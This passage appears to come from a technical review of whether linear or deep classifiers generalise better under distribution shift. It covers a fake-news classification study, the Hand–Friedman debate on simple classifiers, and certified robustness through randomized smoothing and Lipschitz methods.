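Most of the later exceptions involve features that predict the label only in the training source. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under shift. A team that keeps only the most accurate models will miss the ones that do best under shift on such data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that spurious correlations bend the line relating the two accuracies into a moon shape. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation, and proved a lower bound on a linear model's error under shift.

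Newer work also finds that this kind of shift is hard to predict. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data and found that they failed when subgroups of the data carried strong spurious correlations. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined changes in how the data source relates to the label. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on ordinary data didn't reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the change.

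Verma's news study most closely matches the choice between a linear and a deep model on an almost solved task. All the real articles came from one newswire and the fake ones from other outlets. Verma removed the newswire's name and duplicate articles, then compared the best linear classifier, which used word and word-pair counts, with DistilBERT, a six-layer pretrained language model. F1 combines the share of fake articles caught with the share of flagged articles that are fake, and average precision measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones. Both have a maximum of 1.

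| Measure | Linear | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, new articles on the same topics | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Loss of average precision on new topics | 0.052 | 0.129 |
| F1 on new topics, with the original share of fake articles | 0.943 | 0.689 |

The deeper model did better than the linear model on ordinary data but much worse on new topics. Its score of 0.9995 on validation articles did not reveal this weakness. Testing on later articles would have revealed little about the linear model's weaknesses either, since its average precision fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964 over time. Verma's explanation is that both models had learned the publishers' house styles, the larger one more thoroughly. On LIAR, a separate collection of short fact-checked statements, every model performed close to chance, so the linear model wasn't detecting falsehood either.

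These results come from one dataset and one random seed, and DistilBERT differs from the linear model in pretraining and input as well as depth. The choice of linear model also mattered, since logistic regression's average precision fell by 0.097 on new topics, almost twice the drop for the best linear classifier.

### Whether artificial damage resembles real damage

Even a test of the right general kind may not match real conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every part of a street scene. Average performance under artificial corruptions correlated strongly with performance in real bad weather and poor light, which supports the third premise. In a similar comparison by corruption type in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), artificial snow was a good predictor of performance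 in real adverse conditions, but artificial fog and brightness changes were weak predictors.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer measures robustness to unfamiliar images, because models trained on large web collections have already seen blur and compression. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of models can change as a corruption gets stronger, which an average over severities hides. For a particular deployment, a few hundred labelled inputs from the real setting are probably more useful than a high rank on a general benchmark.

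### The same premises in defence of simple models

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) uses nearly the same premises to argue for simple classifiers. It first argues that added complexity brings diminishing returns. On ten datasets, Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a linear method from 1936, with the best published result. The linear method achieved 85 to 100 percent of the possible improvement over always guessing the largest class. Complex methods gain the rest by fitting finer details, which Hand argues are the least likely to persist when the population changes.

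The evidence for this last step comes from a British bank. Hand trained a linear rule and a decision tree on 2,500 early loan customers and tested both on later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer, which is about when the bank could first have used the tree. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would only just have learned the outcomes of the first 5,000 by then.

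Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted most of Hand's premises but rejected his conclusion. On one of the ten datasets, the linear method's error was 8.3 percent and the best method's was 1.4 percent. Hand credited the linear method with 91 percent of the possible improvement, but it also made about six times as many errors, and each misdirected letter costs a post office money. Friedman also saw no reason to think older methods resist drift better. Modern methods have a regularisation setting, and a user who expects drift can increase it beyond the value that performs best on held-out data from the same source.

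Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, replied that where populations drift, even a cut in error from 0.1 to 0.01 percent might not be trustworthy, although small gains can matter in medical screening. Hand saw no reason to expect a heavily regularised modern method to beat a simple one if nobody knows how much extra regularisation is needed. In a separate *Comment*, Stine had hoped for more examples of complex models failing, and Hand's case does rest heavily on that one bank. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added, however, that a small lead still counts if it holds over a whole range of class ratios and error costs, and that classifiers can be compared over such a range.

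I think Friedman has the better of the argument about drift, since a simple form doesn't guarantee that a rule relies on stable features.

 

Hand's argument shows that the three premises favour the more robust model, but depth is a poor guide to which model that is. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent can rely on spurious features even in easy tasks. In the tests of probes under distribution shift, the pooling rule and the training data usually mattered more than extra layers.

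### What each kind of model can guarantee

Linear models have a clear practical advantage in proving robustness to small input changes, and such a proof can replace a stress test for those changes. The distance formula gives a linear model's exact robustness radius for any input, including one received in deployment. A system could therefore send every input within a chosen distance of the boundary to a person.

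Certification methods for networks usually give only a lower bound on robustness. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sorts these methods into three families. Relaxation methods replace each nonlinear step with simpler bounds and carry these through the network. Lipschitz methods bound how fast the output can change. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that, because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, these methods multiply the constants of the layers and design each layer to keep the product small. The third family, randomized smoothing, gives the best current results for l2 changes, along with Lipschitz networks.

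Randomized smoothing turns a network into a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the radius within which that answer can't change:

R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers. With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the radius is sΦ⁻¹(p₁). This is the same formula that gives the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate in noise, so for a linear rule smoothing recovers the exact distance.

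In practice, p₁ is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, the guarantee therefore holds with a chosen probability, not with certainty. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, p₁ is at least 0.99993 at 99.9 percent confidence, and the radius is 3.8s, the largest that 100,000 copies can certify. Larger noise raises this maximum but also makes the network's answers less consistent.

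The lower bound that smoothing certifies for a network can still exceed a linear model's exact margin. In the hundred-cluster task, the hand-built network errs so rarely at s = 10 that it would almost always give 100,000 noisy copies of an input the same label. That would certify a radius of 38, nearly four times the best linear margin of 10. Smoothing would certify a much smaller radius for the networks that ordinary training produces on this task.

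Guarantees remain modest on hard image tasks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet for l2 changes of up to 0.5. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz methods to networks with billions of parameters. One of the earlier methods it lists, a 2025 network with 75 million parameters, was 41.2 percent accurate on Tiny-ImageNet, and its certified accuracy fell from 29.0 to 12.1 percent as the required radius grew. Certified robustness also varies with the random seed used in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that an unusually robust MNIST network stayed robust on a second test set, but that on another dataset, Mars Frost, the advantage mostly did not carry over.

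A certified radius also protects against a distribution shift if the shift moves each correctly classified input by less than its radius, as a slightly miscalibrated sensor might. When the size of the shift has no known limit, as with data from a new hospital or articles on a new topic, knowing a linear rule's exact distance to the decision boundary is no more help than knowing a network's lower bound on that distance.
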